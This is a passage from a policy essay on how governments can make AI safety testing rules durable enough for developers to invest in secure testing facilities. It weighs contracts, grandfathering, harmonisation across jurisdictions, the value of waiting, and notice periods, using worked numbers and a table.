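Long contracts give the investor a claim in court. A government could sign a ten-year agreement to buy testing time at a developer's facility, with damages if it cancels. This protects the developer better than a general law does, because a new majority would have to pay damages or pass an overriding law to end the contract. The Italian case suggests that such claims can be slow and uncertain. A long contract can also leave the government paying for a facility that no longer suits the models being tested.

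An up-front grant needs no later promise, but it does not make the rule itself last longer.

Grandfathering suits subsidies better than safety rules. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* models a renewable-energy producer whose guaranteed price may be cut before it signs a contract. When the cut is more likely or larger, the producer is willing to invest sooner, because signing secures the old terms. A safety rule gives a developer nothing similar to keep after repeal, because much of the developer's benefit comes from being allowed to sell while unprepared rivals are not, and repeal lets everyone sell. Grandfathering can still protect a developer against stricter rules, for example if the regulator agrees to accept a facility's shielding for ten years after approval.

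Matching rules across jurisdictions could help more. Suppose two governments impose the same testing duty, each accounts for half of the facility's $12 million rule-dependent benefit, and each is 30 per cent likely to repeal its rule within a year. If only one repeals, the facility is still worth the $100 million it cost, so the developer loses money only if both repeal. If the governments decide independently, the chance of that is 9 per cent, just below the developer's threshold, so it builds now. If they always act together, the chance is 30 per cent, so it waits.

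Governments influence one another on AI. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries that fear losing a technological race treat safety rules as a handicap and remove them together. If he is right, having similar rules in several countries protects an investment least when political pressure is greatest. Fabrizio found that firms trusted regional demand more than demand from their own state, which suggests that some diversification is possible, at least among American states.

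Fabrizio suggests that governments also invest in things that lose value if the policy ends, such as power lines to new wind farms, or add procedural steps before a policy can change. Similarly, a government that has hired and trained a permanent team of AI inspectors would waste that investment by repealing the testing rule.

### The case for keeping rules revisable

All of these devices make a rule harder to change, which is a serious drawback if the rule is wrong. In *The Value of Waiting*, an American Enterprise Institute essay, Rinehart (2025) argues that governments also have an option to wait. A regulator that acts now gives up the chance to act later with better information. An assessment of a new rule should therefore count this lost flexibility against the rule's benefits, just as the return on a developer's investment has to cover the value of the option it gives up.

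Rinehart thinks waiting need not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also points to discrimination law, consumer protection and product recall powers. He concedes that a regulator's option to act later creates uncertainty for companies, but argues that hasty state laws meant to remove that uncertainty could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty itself.

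In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) share his doubts about early rules but want governments to do much more in the meantime. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the best reasoning systems available. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required a new act.

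A rule that required developers to build a particular kind of infrastructure could do more damage than one that set a bad threshold. If the required design were wrong, every developer would spend heavily on it, and those that had complied might then defend the rule as they would a good one. Early commitment could also use up money and political support that a better rule would later need. These risks are a strong reason not to pursue regulatory certainty for its own sake.

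Winter and Bullock propose building the capacity to regulate before using it. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and pay for independent testing, with almost no limit on public spending. Detailed duties could come later, through rules that take effect when a specified event occurs or through definitions that an agency can update. Bullock (2026) accepts that a libertarian may see this as giving the government the capacity to regulate and hoping that it does not invent reasons to use it.

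They reject simple waiting because governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. But developers also need years to build secure facilities. If a government postpones every duty until the danger is obvious, it may have skilled inspectors but be unable to require secure testing in practice, because no suitable facilities exist.

### Revising rules predictably

A notice period could reduce the developer's loss from having built too early while preserving much of the government's flexibility. The legislature could still vote for repeal in a year's time, but the rule would stay in force for a fixed period after the vote, and the developer would keep its $12 million a year during that period.

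| Notice after a repeal vote | Value of the facility after the vote ($m) | Loss from having built ($m) | Chance of repeal above which the developer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 60.0 | 10% |
| 2 years | 60.8 | 39.2 | 15% |
| 5 years | 85.5 | 14.5 | 41% |
| 8 years | 104.0 | None | Never waits |

If the chance of repeal is 30 per cent, the developer will build now only if it is guaranteed a little over four years' notice of repeal. That is a long time to keep a rule the legislature has rejected, and far too long if the rule is making models less safe.

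Shorter notice of a rule change is enough for equipment that ages quickly. In the earlier comparison, two years' notice would preserve most of the rule-dependent benefit of the fast-ageing tool, but less than a fifth of that of the building. A government could give long notice of changes to requirements for walls, shielding and entrances, and much shorter notice of changes to those for tests and monitoring software, which are the most likely to go out of date.

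A published formula works when the government can foresee the kind of change, if not its size. It could raise a computing threshold each year in line with the power of new chips, so a developer could predict whether the rule would still cover it and its rivals. Such a formula would not have accounted for DeepSeek, because a model that achieves more with less computing falls further below a rising threshold. An agency needs some discretion to deal with such surprises. It can limit the damage to investment by announcing in advance when it will review the rules and which requirements it may change.

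Conditional rules have a different weakness, which is that they may trigger construction too late. A rule might require isolated testing once a model passes a published test of its hacking ability. Developers could then prepare designs and sites cheaply and postpone most of the cost. But if construction takes two years, the trigger has to come at least two years before the facility is needed, and nobody can forecast AI capabilities that reliably. If a government wants the option of using the items that take longest to build, it has to get construction started early. An up-front grant can do this while leaving the detailed testing duties open to revision.

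Predictable revision protects developers better when rules change because of honest mistakes or new information than when they change because of political hostility. A legislature determined to abolish a rule can abolish its notice period in the same act. Developers that built early would have firmer protection if the government also signed contracts promising to compensate them whenever it cut the notice short. The government could still change the rule immediately if it paid that compensation.
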